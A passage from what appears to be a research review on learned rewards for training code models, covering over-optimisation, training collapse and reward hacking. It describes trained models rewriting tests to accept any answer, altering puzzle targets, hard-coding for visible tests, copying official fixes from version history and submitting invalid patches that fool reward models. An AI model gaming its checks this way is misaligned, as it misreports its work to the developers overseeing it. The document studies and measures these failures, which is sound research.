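When training on SkyworkRM collapsed, its reward scores fell too. Over-optimisation in the strict sense requires the proxy reward to keep rising while the gold reward falls, so this collapse doesn't qualify. Under the tilting formula, the average proxy reward never falls as optimisation pressure rises, so something must have gone wrong in the training process itself. Invalid responses may have contributed, since the safeguards recovered part of the loss, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

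The policy trained on AceCodeRM instead got steadily worse. This looks more like over-optimisation, and it would fit Zeng and colleagues' suspicion of reward hacking. Zhu and colleagues don't report whether AceCodeRM's scores were still rising while the policy declined, so we can't tell. Rising scores would mean the policy was exploiting the reward model's mistakes, while falling scores would mean this was a slower version of the SkyworkRM failure.

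Both policies still have higher benchmark averages (29.3% and 33.2%) than the untrained model (25.0%). Either they gained more early in training than they lost later, or they were scored before the worst of the decline. The averages alone would make both rewards look moderately useful and would not show that continued training was doing harm.

Collapse and over-optimisation need different remedies. A developer can detect a collapse by watching the reward, and a more stable training setup may prevent it. Over-optimisation does not show in the reward curve, and a more stable setup would only train the policy more efficiently to write the wrong programs.

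### Could fixed data have predicted these results?

SkyworkRM and CodeScaler score almost the same on the correctness pairs in the Themis benchmark, but the policies trained with them as rewards differ by more than nine points. CodeScaler scores much higher than SkyworkRM on the adversarial version of those pairs. This fits the idea that a training reward needs to withstand superficial changes, although two models are too few to establish it.

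Zhu and colleagues provide a slightly larger comparison of five reward models, with three figures for each. The first is the score from best-of-8 selection on coding benchmarks. The second is accuracy on RM-Bench, a general test of whether a reward model prefers good answers to bad ones in chat, mathematics, code and safety. The third is the average score of the 8-billion-parameter policy after training on the reward. The coding averages here include LiveBench, so they differ slightly from those above.

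| Reward model | Best-of-8 | RM-Bench | Policy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkyworkRM-8B | 41.2 | 81.5 | 28.7 |
| AceCodeRM-7B | 40.5 | 72.2 | 32.3 |
| CodeScaler-1.7B | 38.2 | 78.8 | 33.4 |
| CodeScaler-4B | 39.8 | 82.9 | 36.0 |
| CodeScaler-8B | 44.2 | 84.1 | 36.8 |

SkyworkRM is second-best at best-of-8 selection but worst for training. The smallest CodeScaler is worst at selection but trains a better policy than either SkyworkRM or AceCodeRM. The rank correlation between best-of-8 results and training results is only 0.1. The correlation between RM-Bench scores and training results is 0.7, both for the full benchmark and for its code questions alone.

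This is suggestive at most, because five models in random order would show a rank correlation of 0.7 or higher about 12% of the time. The reward model also wasn't the only difference between the runs, since CodeScaler had the safeguards and SkyworkRM didn't. SkyworkRM would probably still rank last with the safeguards, since it then averages 32.0% on the four benchmarks and AceCodeRM averages 33.2%, but the safeguards make the gap between the two much smaller.

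All three figures improve with size among the three CodeScaler models, which share their training data and safeguards. The disagreement comes entirely from the two outside models. Best-of-N may therefore be a good guide for comparing sizes of one reward model, but misleading for comparing models from different projects. Shum and colleagues' two reward models for repository repair suggest the same risk, since they had similar best-of-N gains but very different training results.

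Another weakness of the best-of-8 figures as a predictor is that the programs came from ReasonFlux-Coder-7B, which Zhu and colleagues weren't training. A reward model could choose well among those programs but poorly among programs from the model being trained, or the reverse.

### Longer training and problems without tests

To try CodeScaler on problems without tests, Zhu and colleagues took the 8-billion-parameter policy they had already trained on DeepCoder with CodeScaler's rewards and trained it further on about 44,000 new problems, with CodeScaler as the only source of reward. GPT-4o wrote problems of this kind from combinations of topics that often occur together in an existing dataset.

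The earlier version of the paper, which stops at 32,000 problems, gives results every 50 steps. The four-benchmark average starts at 38.5%, stays below 38.8% for the first 150 steps, and reaches 39.8% after 250. About half of the gain comes from CodeForces, which rises by 2.6 points, while CodeContests rises by only 0.1. So the policy improved slightly and didn't collapse. But no comparison run trained for the same number of steps on the old problems, so the gain may come from the extra training as much as from the new problems.

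Zhu and colleagues also extended a run to 650 steps, more than twice the usual length. The policy wrote eight programs for each of 128 problems per step, or about 666,000 programs in total. Both CodeScaler's score and the policy's pass@1, its success rate with a single attempt per problem, rose. This is the study's strongest evidence against over-optimisation, because it tracks the learned reward alongside a measure that comes from running code. If the reward had a flaw that was easy to exploit, its score would probably have stopped tracking pass@1 by then.

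Failure could still come later in training. Zhu and colleagues found that CodeScaler is biased towards longer code, and a policy can lengthen its programs a little at a time. In Gao and colleagues' experiments on chat, answers kept getting longer after length had stopped helping. With code, the bias could be harmless for hundreds of steps, as long as longer programs also tend to handle more cases. It could then start to matter once the policy has few real improvements left to make.

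These results also don't show how well CodeScaler ranks programs from a policy trained on its own scores. Its AUROC of 0.879 was measured on programs from a policy trained on test results, the same kind of policy that supplied CodeScaler's training pairs. Training on CodeScaler's scores reinforces whatever it scores highly, including any mistakes it overrates. The resulting programs are therefore a harder test, and the 0.879 is weak evidence of how well CodeScaler would rank them. Rising benchmark scores don't show that the ranking held up, because quality in the three-program example kept rising after the ranking had broken down. The results show that CodeScaler led to better programs, but its ranking may have either held up or worsened during training.

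## What happened when learned rewards trained agents to repair whole repositories?

In runs of up to about 100 steps, good learned rewards have trained repair agents almost as well as tests have. Training collapsed in two other runs that used a weaker reward model. None of the projects tracked how accurately the reward ranked the agent's own attempts as training went on.

In repository repair, the policy works as an agent. It receives a problem report and a copy of a software project, then searches files, edits code and usually runs commands, often for dozens of turns. It then submits its changes as a patch. A problem counts as resolved if the patch passes hidden tests, and the resolve rate is the share of problems resolved. Most of the results below come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real GitHub problems that people have checked.

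A learned reward gives the whole attempt a single score. Some reward models read only the patch, while others read the trajectory, which is the full record of the agent's messages, commands and command output. A trajectory contains more evidence, but it also contains the agent's claims about its work, which the agent could learn to make more persuasive. Trajectories are also long. Shum and colleagues found that a reward model limited to 32,000 tokens could score only 12.5% of attempts, while one that could read 128,000 tokens could score 99.5% of them.

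### Equal at selection, different in training

Shum and colleagues built SWE-RM, a reward model that reads up to 256,000 tokens and uses 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time. They collected more than 400,000 attempts by Qwen and Claude models, labelled them with tests, and trained SWE-RM on the roughly 100,000 that were usable. They also dropped every task that no attempt had solved, because its tests might be unfair.

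SWE-RM is very good at selecting among an agent's attempts. Using it to choose the best of 32 attempts raised the resolve rate from 51.6% to 62.0% for Qwen3-Coder-Flash, and from 67.0% to 74.6% for the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max. Its AUROC was 0.783 on Flash's attempts and 0.768 on Max's. An older reward model, the SWE-Gym Verifier, had nearly the same AUROC on Flash's attempts (0.776), but selecting with it gave a resolve rate of only 51.2%, slightly below the 51.6% for a single attempt. The older model can process at most 32,000 tokens, which may explain part of the difference.

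Shum and colleagues found the opposite mismatch when they trained two smaller trial versions, Verifier A and Verifier B. The two were almost equally useful for selection but differed in AUROC and calibration. The researchers then used each as the reward in reinforcement learning.

| | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from best-of-N selection | 4.7 points | 4.5 points |
| AUROC | 0.764 | 0.669 |
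| Expected calibration error | 0.077 | 0.210 |
| Training examples | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Correct to wrong attempts in training data | 2:1 | 1:4 |
| Models that wrote those attempts | Several | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Source of tasks | Several collections | SWE-rebench |
| Reinforcement learning | Smooth improvement | Instability, then collapse |

These two runs show that verifiers with equal gains from best-of-N selection can produce different results in training. The runs can't isolate which property of Verifier B caused the collapse, because AUROC and calibration got worse together and the training data differed in three ways.

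Another possible explanation is that Verifier B learned only from attempts by a Claude model, while the policy in training was a Qwen model. Verifier A's mixed data included attempts by Qwen models. In *RewardBench 2*, a mismatch between reward model and policy was enough to spoil PPO training for chat.

Shum and colleagues also varied the three ingredients separately in other reward models. On attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Max, moving from a 2:1 to a 1:4 ratio lowered AUROC by 0.013, and using only Claude's attempts lowered it by 0.023. Using only SWE-rebench tasks raised it by 0.008. Added together, these effects would account for less than a third of the 0.095 gap between the two verifiers. The rest may come from interactions between the ingredients or from chance differences between training runs.

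The graph of the two runs shows only the resolve rate, not the proxy reward, so, as with AceCodeRM, we can't tell over-optimisation from a breakdown in training.

### Does poor calibration break training?

Shum and colleagues argue that AUROC and calibration both matter for reinforcement learning. Their case for calibration is weaker, because their training method, like GRPO, normalises scores within each group, which cancels some kinds of miscalibration.

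In an appendix, they offer a derivation for a simpler method that uses the raw score. Let τ be an attempt, r(τ) its score, and c(τ) its true correctness, 1 or 0. They claim that if r is perfectly calibrated, then

mean of r(τ) · ∇log π(τ) = mean of c(τ) · ∇log π(τ)

where ∇log π(τ) is the change to the policy's parameters that makes attempt τ more likely. The left side is the update from the learned reward, and the right side is the ideal update.

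A perfectly calibrated reward model can still leave the two sides unequal. Suppose a reward model scores every attempt at a task with the policy's pass rate on that task. It is perfectly calibrated because, for example, 30% of the attempts that score 0.3 are correct. But the left side is zero, since equal rewards favour no attempt over another, while the right side still favours the correct ones. If the policy passes half of the tasks 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, this useless reward has a pooled AUROC of 0.90, far higher than SWE-RM's.

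Shum and colleagues plot both verifiers' scores for 32 attempts at each of eight randomly chosen tasks. Verifier A mostly scores a task's correct attempts high and its wrong ones low, while Verifier B's scores for the two overlap. These plots are better evidence about the collapse than the calibration figures, although they cover only eight tasks.

### Adding the learned score to the test result

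The main training experiment uses SWE-RM itself. Shum and colleagues started from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that they had already fine-tuned on agent tasks. They trained it with GSPO, a variant of GRPO that applies the clipping rule to a whole attempt instead of to each token. The model made 16 attempts per task, and they used no KL penalty.

They compared four rewards: tests alone, SWE-RM alone, a poorly calibrated reward model alone, and a hybrid of tests and SWE-RM. If s is SWE-RM's score, between 0 and 1, the hybrid reward is

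- 1 + s if the patch passes the tests
- s if the agent finished but the patch fails
- −0.5 + s if the agent didn't finish

A passing attempt therefore gets a reward between 1 and 2, and any other attempt gets at most 1. SWE-RM's score can change the order among passing attempts or among failing ones, but however inaccurate it is, it can't put a failing attempt above a passing one. It can put an unfinished attempt above a finished one that failed. For example, an unfinished attempt with a SWE-RM score of 0.9 gets a reward of 0.4, while a finished but failing attempt with a score of 0.3 gets 0.3.

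The formula keeps passing attempts ranked above failing ones, but it does not guarantee the direction of the update. In one example group, three of four attempts pass.

| Tests | Learned score | Hybrid reward | Advantage with hybrid | Advantage with tests alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| Pass | 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| Pass | 0.1 | 1.1 | −0.77 | 0.58 |
| Fail | 0.9 | 0.9 | −1.21 | −1.73 |

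The third attempt passes the tests, but the update makes the model less likely to produce it because SWE-RM gives it a low score. This is useful if the patch is wrong and the tests were too weak to catch it, but harmful if SWE-RM's score is wrong.

When every attempt in a group passes, the added 1 cancels out and the learned score alone determines the update. The same happens when every attempt finishes and fails. Tests alone would give no training signal in these groups, so the hybrid reward has the most to add there, but nothing in them corrects SWE-RM's errors.

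After about 100 steps, training with the hybrid reward reached 54.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for tests alone. Training with SWE-RM alone improved the policy quickly at first but converged less well later, which Shum and colleagues attribute to errors in SWE-RM's scores. This pattern would be consistent with over-optimisation, but the scores may also have just stopped distinguishing usefully between the policy's attempts.

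The results below are the policies' resolve rates on three other sets of repair tasks and their success rates on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks.

| Reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| SWE-RM alone | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests alone | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
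| Poorly calibrated model alone | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

The hybrid's lead on SWE-bench Verified is 15 problems out of 500. On its own, that could be chance, but the hybrid also leads on all four other benchmarks, so the advantage is probably real. SWE-RM alone and tests alone perform similarly.

The poorly calibrated model, which is not Verifier B, did far worse everywhere, but calibration wasn't its only fault. Shum and colleagues trained it on 5,000 examples, a twentieth of SWE-RM's data, all written by Claude Sonnet 4 on SWE-rebench tasks. They also describe its AUROC as lower. Its results show how poorly training can go with a weak reward model, but they don't isolate the effect of calibration. The table also omits the starting policy's scores, so the policy trained on this reward may have got worse or may only have failed to improve.

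The hybrid still requires running tests. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026), whose members helped to build SWE-RM, combines tests with learned judgement in another way. The team keeps tests as the reward for repository repair and uses an AI judge to remove tasks whose descriptions are unclear or don't match their tests. Training on the remaining tasks gave better results on two of three benchmarks and similar results on the third.

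### Judging patches against each other

Other projects train the agent without running any tests. *Scalable Supervision for Software Agents via Patch Reasoning* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) introduces R4P, a 32-billion-parameter reward model that reads the problem report and four candidate patches but is not given tests, the trajectory or a reference fix. It writes out its reasoning about the patches, then lists the ones it classifies as correct.

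Judging patches in a group lets the model compare them. If three edit the same function and the fourth edits something else, that difference is a clue to where the bug is. Before any special training, the underlying language model judged 55.9% of patches correctly when it saw them one at a time and 61.9% when it saw them in groups of four. Xu and colleagues then trained it by reinforcement learning, using the share of the four patches it judged correctly as the reward. This raised its accuracy to 72.2% on 1,340 patches, about half of them correct, written by four other agents. Accuracy was close to 90% when the patches in a group were very similar or very different, and lower in between.

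One of R4P's mistakes concerns a bug in Django, a web framework. Django adapts an object called a handler for each optional component, and it kept the adapted handler even when the component then disabled itself. Two patches fixed this by storing the adapted handler separately until the component was in use. A third patch created the component first and adapted the handler afterwards, so the component received the wrong kind of handler. R4P accepted all three and wrote that the third prepared the handler correctly. Learned rewards have difficulty detecting near misses like this one, which has the right steps in the wrong order.

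Xu and colleagues used R4P to train Mini-SE, a simple agent that can search and edit code but can't run it. The reward was 1 if R4P accepted the patch and 0 otherwise. Mini-SE's resolve rate rose steadily alongside the reward, gaining 10 points to reach 26.2% in under 300 training steps. Xu and colleagues didn't train a comparison agent on test results, so we don't know how much performance, if any, was lost by using R4P instead of tests.

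R4P can be this inaccurate and still work as a reward because it accepts correct patches at a higher rate than wrong ones. Suppose it is wrong about 27.8% of correct patches and 27.8% of wrong ones, and 16% of the agent's patches are correct. Of every 100 patches, it would then accept about 12 correct ones and 23 wrong ones, so two thirds of the patches that training reinforces would be wrong. But each correct patch would be 2.6 times as likely to be accepted as each wrong one, which is enough for the average update to favour correct patches.

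The calculation assumes that R4P's mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong patches. If R4P accepts some recognisable kind of wrong patch more often than others, the policy can learn to write that kind. R4P is less accurate on patches that change only a few lines, and Xu and colleagues advise against rewarding extremely short ones.

### Predicting the test report

Short patches were the problem in one run of SWE-World, the project in which a reward model predicts a test report before giving its verdict. Sun and colleagues replaced the final tests with this model and used a second language model to predict the output of any program the agent runs during an attempt, so the project never executes any code.

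In the main run, this improved a 32-billion-parameter agent from 52.0% to 55.0% on SWE-bench Verified and a 4-billion-parameter agent from 25.6% to 30.0%. Sun and colleagues then trained with a reward model that scored attempts without reasoning first. After step 20, the attempts became much shorter because the policy had learned to submit short, invalid patches that the reward model scored as correct. This is a clear case of a policy gaming a learned code reward, whereas the mechanism behind the collapse with Verifier B is not known.

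When Sun and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model on 4,000 examples, accuracy on fixed data was 71.2% with reasoning and 57.8% without. The lower figure was a warning, because a yes/no reward that is wrong that often leaves a policy many mistakes to find. However, the reward model in the successful run was trained on 21,000 examples and was 75.4% accurate. If the version without reasoning was trained on only 4,000, the amount of data may have contributed to the difference between the runs, along with the reasoning.

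### Searching the repository for evidence

Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Dockerless*, let the reward model look around the project. Their 9-billion-parameter model, also called Dockerless, reads the problem report, the candidate patch and the developer's own fix. It writes two to four questions, such as where the fix should take effect or what else it might break. For each question, a copy of the model searches the repository with read-only commands and reports what it finds. The model then gives a yes/no verdict, which becomes a score in the same way as SWE-RM's. (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, have an agent explore first and write a checklist, against which they score every patch.)

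Dockerless has an AUROC of 0.810 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.721 on a multilingual set when judging patches from other agents, half of them correct. The DeepSWE Verifier, the best older open reward model on SWE-bench Verified, scores 0.667 and 0.629. Much of that lead may come from access to the developer's fix, which the DeepSWE Verifier doesn't use. Without questions or search, Dockerless still reaches 0.783 on SWE-bench Verified, so exploring the repository adds less than 0.03.

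Exploration can still matter in individual cases. One correct patch for matplotlib, a plotting library, was written quite differently from the developer's fix. The DeepSWE Verifier gave it a score of 0.035, while Dockerless confirmed that the change reached both axes of the plot and gave it 0.996.

Zeng, Shi and colleagues compared three rewards for repository repair by training the same starting policy with each, using GRPO for 50 steps with no KL penalty.

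| Reward | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 60.6 | 47.7 | 35.3 |
| DeepSWE Verifier | 60.6 | 47.3 | 34.1 |
| Dockerless | 62.0 | 50.0 | 35.2 |
| Tests | 62.4 | 51.3 | 35.7 |

The agent trained on Dockerless comes within 1.3 points of the agent trained on tests on every benchmark. Part of the gap may come from their environments rather than the reward, because the agent trained on tests worked in a fully installed copy of each project, while the other had only a bare Linux system.

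But even using test results as the reward raised the scores by only 0.4 to 3.6 points. A run that changes the policy so little puts little optimisation pressure on the reward, so we can't tell from it whether Dockerless would remain reliable in a longer run. Most of the improvement that Zeng, Shi and colleagues report over the original Qwen3.5-9B model on the Multilingual and Pro benchmarks came earlier, when they used Dockerless to choose 4,000 good attempts out of 16,000 for ordinary fine-tuning. That step selects from fixed data, so the policy can't adapt to the reward's mistakes.

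The DeepSWE Verifier and Verifier B have almost the same AUROC (0.667 and 0.669), but training with the DeepSWE Verifier did not help, while training with Verifier B collapsed. The two AUROCs were measured on different sets of attempts, and the policies and training methods also differed. Still, there does not seem to be a single AUROC below which training fails.

R4P saves time, taking less than a second per patch, compared with about 50 seconds for running the tests. Dockerless takes about three minutes, though that is only 7% of the time for a whole attempt. It instead saves the work of building a test environment for every project.

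### Did the rewards still work on the trained agents' patches?

The accuracy figures for all four reward models come from other agents' attempts or from attempts collected before reinforcement learning began. Shum and colleagues measured SWE-RM on attempts by Qwen3-Coder and one other agent, not by the policy they were training. Zeng, Shi and colleagues don't report Dockerless's accuracy on patches from the agent it trained.

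Two projects indirectly checked whether the reward model still tracked test results after training, by using it to select among the trained agent's own patches. Using R4P to choose from 16 of Mini-SE's patches raised the resolve rate from 26.2% to 32.8%, so R4P's judgements of that agent's patches were still informative after up to 300 steps of training against R4P. In SWE-World, choosing from eight attempts raised the trained agent's resolve rate from 55.0% to 68.2%, about three times the gain from two older reward models. But SWE-World's reward model is given the benchmark's hidden tests and the developer's fix when it makes its selection.

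Neither check shows whether the reward had become less accurate, because neither project reports the gain from selecting among the same agent's patches before reinforcement learning. If R4P had added 10 points before training, a gain of 6.6 points afterwards would be a decline. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that R4P's scores may drift away from true quality because its weights stay fixed while the agent improves. Selection is also a lenient test, as Verifier B's results showed.

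## How do code models game the rewards they are trained on?

The SWE-World agent that learned to submit short, invalid patches could not have gamed a test-based reward this way, because an invalid patch fails as soon as the tests run. Policies game test-based rewards in other ways. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) classifies gaming by what the policy exploits, from surface features such as length and formatting to the files and tools that produce the score. For code, the ways a policy can game a reward depend mostly on whether the reward is computed by running the program or only by reading it.

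### Rewards that run tests

*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) lists the known ways of gaming tests in a repository: changing or deleting them, writing special cases for the tests' inputs, and ending the program early with a success signal. An agent can also submit a correct patch without working it out. In early training runs for *Maco-RL* (2026), agents retrieved the official fix from a project's version history or copied the missing code from a leftover build of the project.

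Gaming is hard to count in real repositories because deciding whether a patch really solves the problem takes careful judgement. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task that allows an exact count. The policy must combine a few given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, using each number once. It receives one file with the puzzle and another with the test that checks the answer, and it returns both. The proxy reward is 1 if the returned test passes. The true reward, which is not used in training, depends on whether the answer solves the original puzzle. An attempt that earns the proxy reward but not the true reward counts as gaming.

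Khalifa and colleagues trained eight open models on the proxy reward with GRPO. Six got better at the puzzles without gaming the test. The other two, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, learned to game it. By the end of training, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct gamed the test in about 60% of its attempts.

Khalifa and colleagues then added a common preparatory step, in which a model first learns to imitate a stronger one. The stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, wrote about 16,000 solutions, and they kept the 15,599 that passed the returned test. The filter did not remove solutions that passed by gaming the test, which made up about 1.2% of those kept. The table shows how five of the six models that had not gamed the test behaved with and without this step.

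| Policy | Gaming after reinforcement learning alone | Gaming after imitation, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Near 0% | Over 96% |
| Qwen3-8B | Near 0% | Over 96% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Near 0% | Under 20% |
| Qwen3-4B | Near 0% | Under 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Near 0% | Near 0% |

All of the models almost never gamed the reward just after the imitation step, so a check at that point would have missed the problem. Reinforcement learning then made this rare behaviour more common. In the two worst cases, the true reward fell while the test-based proxy reward rose, which is over-optimisation in the strict sense.

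The share of gamed examples seems to matter more than their number. In another experiment, Khalifa and colleagues used only 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were gamed. Llama-3.2-3B ended up gaming about 80% of the time at all three levels. The 5% set had only 100 gamed examples, whereas the same model had gamed less than 20% of the time after training on a larger set with roughly 190.

The examples also affected how the models gamed the test. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained on o4-mini's solutions, almost always replaced the test with one that accepts any answer. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, trained by reinforcement learning alone, left the test intact and changed the puzzle. For instance, when it couldn't reach 57, it wrote an expression equal to 175 and changed the target to 175.

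Gaming carried over to ordinary programming problems. Khalifa and colleagues gave three of the trained models HumanEval problems with up to three of the tests visible. A language model then judged whether each solution that passed the visible tests had been written only to pass them. The share judged to be gaming the tests in this way rose from 3% before any training to 38% after it for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. For Qwen3-8B, it was 3% after imitation and 17% after reinforcement learning. One function that was supposed to return a number's largest divisor smaller than the number itself returned 1 for every input, because the visible tests used only 3 and 7.

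These percentages leave out solutions that failed the visible tests, so they are not shares of all attempts. The language model's verdicts agreed only moderately to substantially with human ones. The HumanEval problems used the same two-file layout as the puzzles, which may have helped the habit carry over. On harder LeetCode problems, the shares after training were 10% to 14%.

Removing the gamed examples before the imitation step was the most effective remedy. Gaming then stayed near zero, and the true reward reached about 0.78, the highest of any condition. Telling the model not to touch the test also suppressed gaming, but the stricter of two such instructions reduced the true reward to zero.

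The same risk applies to learned rewards. Zeng, Shi and colleagues, for example, first trained their agent to imitate attempts that Dockerless had chosen. If a reward model overrates some kind of wrong patch, this step can teach the agent to write such patches, and training on the same reward can then make them common. Nobody has yet tested this with a learned code reward.

Better tests can also be hard to write. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) reports that 61.9% of the tests language models wrote to close loopholes rejected the known correct fix.

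### Can another model spot the gaming?

Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, tested how well language models detect gaming. Their benchmark, TRACE, contains 517 transcripts of coding sessions, 268 gamed and 249 honest. It covers 54 kinds of gaming in four broad groups:

- exploiting the test suite, for example by changing tests or targeting particular cases
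- degrading the solution, for example with hard-coded values or a flood of comments
- exploiting context, such as leaked information or tools used in unintended ways
- manipulating the execution environment, such as time limits

A Claude model wrote the transcripts in TRACE, and three software engineers checked them. TRACE therefore shows which kinds of gaming people know to look for, but not how often each kind arises in training.

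The best detector, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it read one transcript at a time and 63% when it could compare several. The second figure is an F1 score averaged over the gamed and honest classes, although Deshpande and colleagues describe it as the share of gamed transcripts found. On an even mix of the two, coin flips would score about 50%. Claude Opus 4.5 never flagged an honest transcript as gamed but missed most of the gamed ones. These models date from January 2026 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

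The detectors were much better at identifying the type of gaming when it involved changes to tests than when it involved style or leaked information. They also tended not to flag a transcript if the user in it had accepted the result or the agent had been open about its shortcut. The weakness on style matters for learned rewards because style is one of the few things a policy can change to raise a text-based score without changing what the program does.

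### Rewards that analyse the text

*Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces REAL, a training method that uses a static analyser, which inspects code for defects without running it. The quality reward is 1 if the analyser finds no defects and 0 otherwise. In early experiments that used only this reward, the policy learned to write empty programs or only comments, which scored 1 because they contained no code for the analyser to flag.

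Yao and colleagues give no figures for those early runs, but they later trained policies of three sizes on the quality reward alone. The table gives results, in per cent, on two sets of test problems: APPS+, which checks maintainability, mainly through type annotations, and SecCodePLT+, which checks security. "Solved" means a program passed all its unit tests, and "clean" means the analyser found no defects.

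| Problems | Policy | Solved before | Solved after | Clean before | Clean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS+ | 0.5B | 19.7 | 4.4 | 21.8 | 99.8 |
| APPS+ | 3B | 49.9 | 46.6 | 14.1 | 93.8 |
| APPS+ | 7B | 59.0 | 56.5 | 15.8 | 94.4 |
| SecCodePLT+ | 0.5B | 12.8 | 7.3 | 36.0 | 92.7 |
| SecCodePLT+ | 3B | 28.0 | 15.9 | 33.5 | 90.2 |
| SecCodePLT+ | 7B | 29.9 | 34.1 | 39.0 | 83.5 |

The smallest policy wrote clean code for 518 of the 519 APPS+ problems but solved only 23 of them, down from 102. The largest policy lost little on APPS+ and improved on SecCodePLT+, probably because a stronger model can add type annotations to a working program, so it gains less by writing a trivial one. Once its code is clean, simplifying it further also doesn't increase this reward.

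Other developers worry about the same collapse. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies, lists trivial code as a known result of optimising a single quality score. *Reinforcement learning to improve large language model-based automated code compliance systems* (2026) describes a penalty of 3 for trivially short output, in a scheme with a maximum score of 1.

On a set of database tasks, training on tests alone raised the share of problems that the 7-billion-parameter policy solved from 64.7% to 87.1%, but it cut the share of programs free of security defects from 88.2% to 5.9%. A policy can therefore lose a quality that its reward doesn't measure. This isn't gaming the reward, since the programs do what the tests check for. When the policy was trained on the average of the two rewards, 85.9% of its programs were both correct and secure.

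Unlike an analyser, a learned code reward is trained on data that teaches it to score solutions highly, so it should give an empty program a low score. CodeScaler ensures this by setting the reward for an empty program to 0. REAL's collapse is therefore direct evidence about analysers but only indirect evidence about learned rewards.

### Why length and comments are suspect

Length and comments are easier for a policy to change than correctness. Adding a comment or an uncalled function can't break a program, so the policy can safely add either if it raises the score even slightly. Like the error handling in program C, length and comments may also have been correlated with correct code in the reward model's training data.

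Rewards for individual lines make the problem easy to see. *Process Supervision-Guided Policy Optimization for Code Generation* (Dai, Wu et al., 2024) trains a model to score each line of a program. The training label for a line is +1 if the code up to that point can still be completed into a program that passes every test, and −1 if it can't. During reinforcement learning, the line scores have a weight of 0.25 in the reward when the program fails its tests and 0.025 when it passes.

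Suppose the line scores match these labels and the reward adds them up. A correct program of eight lines gets 1 for passing the tests and 8 × 0.025 = 0.2 for its lines, or 1.2. A wrong program with four good lines followed by four bad ones gets 0. But if the wrong program started with eight lines of comments, each would score +1, because a correct program could still follow them. The wrong program would then get 8 × 0.25 = 2, more than the correct one. To prevent this, Dai and colleagues adjust the reward for length and give comments a neutral label.

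Length and comments can still influence a learned reward that gives the whole program one score instead of adding up scores for each line. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) measured this using general language models as judges. They took one correct and one wrong solution to each of 200 contest problems in five programming languages, removed the comments, and then made changes that don't affect what the program does. The table shows the percentage of wrong Python programs that each judge correctly rejected.

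| Change to the program | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.1 | 63.5 | 80.7 |
| A comment that says the code is correct | 51.0 | 51.8 | 65.3 |
| Variable names replaced by 24 random letters | 55.4 | 51.8 | 69.0 |

Long, meaningless names swayed the judges almost as much as an explicit claim of correctness. Adding one unused function had a less consistent effect, lowering Gemini's rejection rate to 56.8% but raising GPT-4o's to 67.2%. Asking the judges to write test cases before giving a verdict didn't remove the biases. These judges are all old models now, and Moon and colleagues didn't train a policy against any of them.

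A fixed comment would probably do limited harm under GRPO. Without the comment, GPT-4o approved 84.7% of correct Python programs and 36.9% of wrong ones. Adding it to wrong programs raised their approval rate to 49.0%, still well below the rate for correct ones. The comment also stops providing an advantage once every program in a group contains it. Length, which CodeScaler also favours, is a more serious concern because a policy can keep making its programs longer. Moon and colleagues found that longer variable names produced a stronger bias.

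Code can grow longer without any gaming. Harder problems can need longer programs, and GRPO can itself lengthen responses, particularly wrong ones, according to work that Kadam cites. Short code can be suspect too, as in SWE-World. A change in average length or in the share of comment lines is best treated as a reason to run the gold tests. Comments don't affect those tests, so if a policy's learned reward and comment share both rise while its gold results stay flat, the policy is probably gaming the reward.

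### Broken code that looks right

*Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (Fetanat, 2026) shows how easily a language-model judge can miss a misplaced bracket, which makes a program useless but hardly changes how it reads. Fetanat used 421 Python problems to repeat an earlier evaluation of a 7-billion-parameter model and two versions of it trained by GRPO, one on tests and one on a strong judge's verdicts. In the original evaluation, under 1% of each version's answers were invalid Python. In the repeat, 63.0% of the test-trained version's answers and 66.9% of the judge-trained version's were invalid, mostly because of a stray or mismatched closing bracket.

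The judge, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, approved 60.6% of the judge-trained version's invalid answers and 83.4% of its valid ones. More than half of the answers it approved could not run. Yet the judge's headline score, the estimated chance that it approves at least one of 32 answers to a problem, fell only from 96.7% to 94.0%. CodeScaler's syntax check would catch such errors.

Gaming probably didn't cause the broken code. The test-trained version produced almost as much of it, even though code that can't run earns nothing from tests, and both versions had written valid code in the first evaluation. Fetanat couldn't establish the cause and doesn't rule out a fault in how the trained models were loaded. The study therefore shows that the judge misses some broken code, but not that a model learned to exploit this. Since the judge still approved valid code more often than broken code,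 training on its verdicts would on average favour code that parses, though less strongly than training on tests would.

### Which kinds of gaming work against which reward

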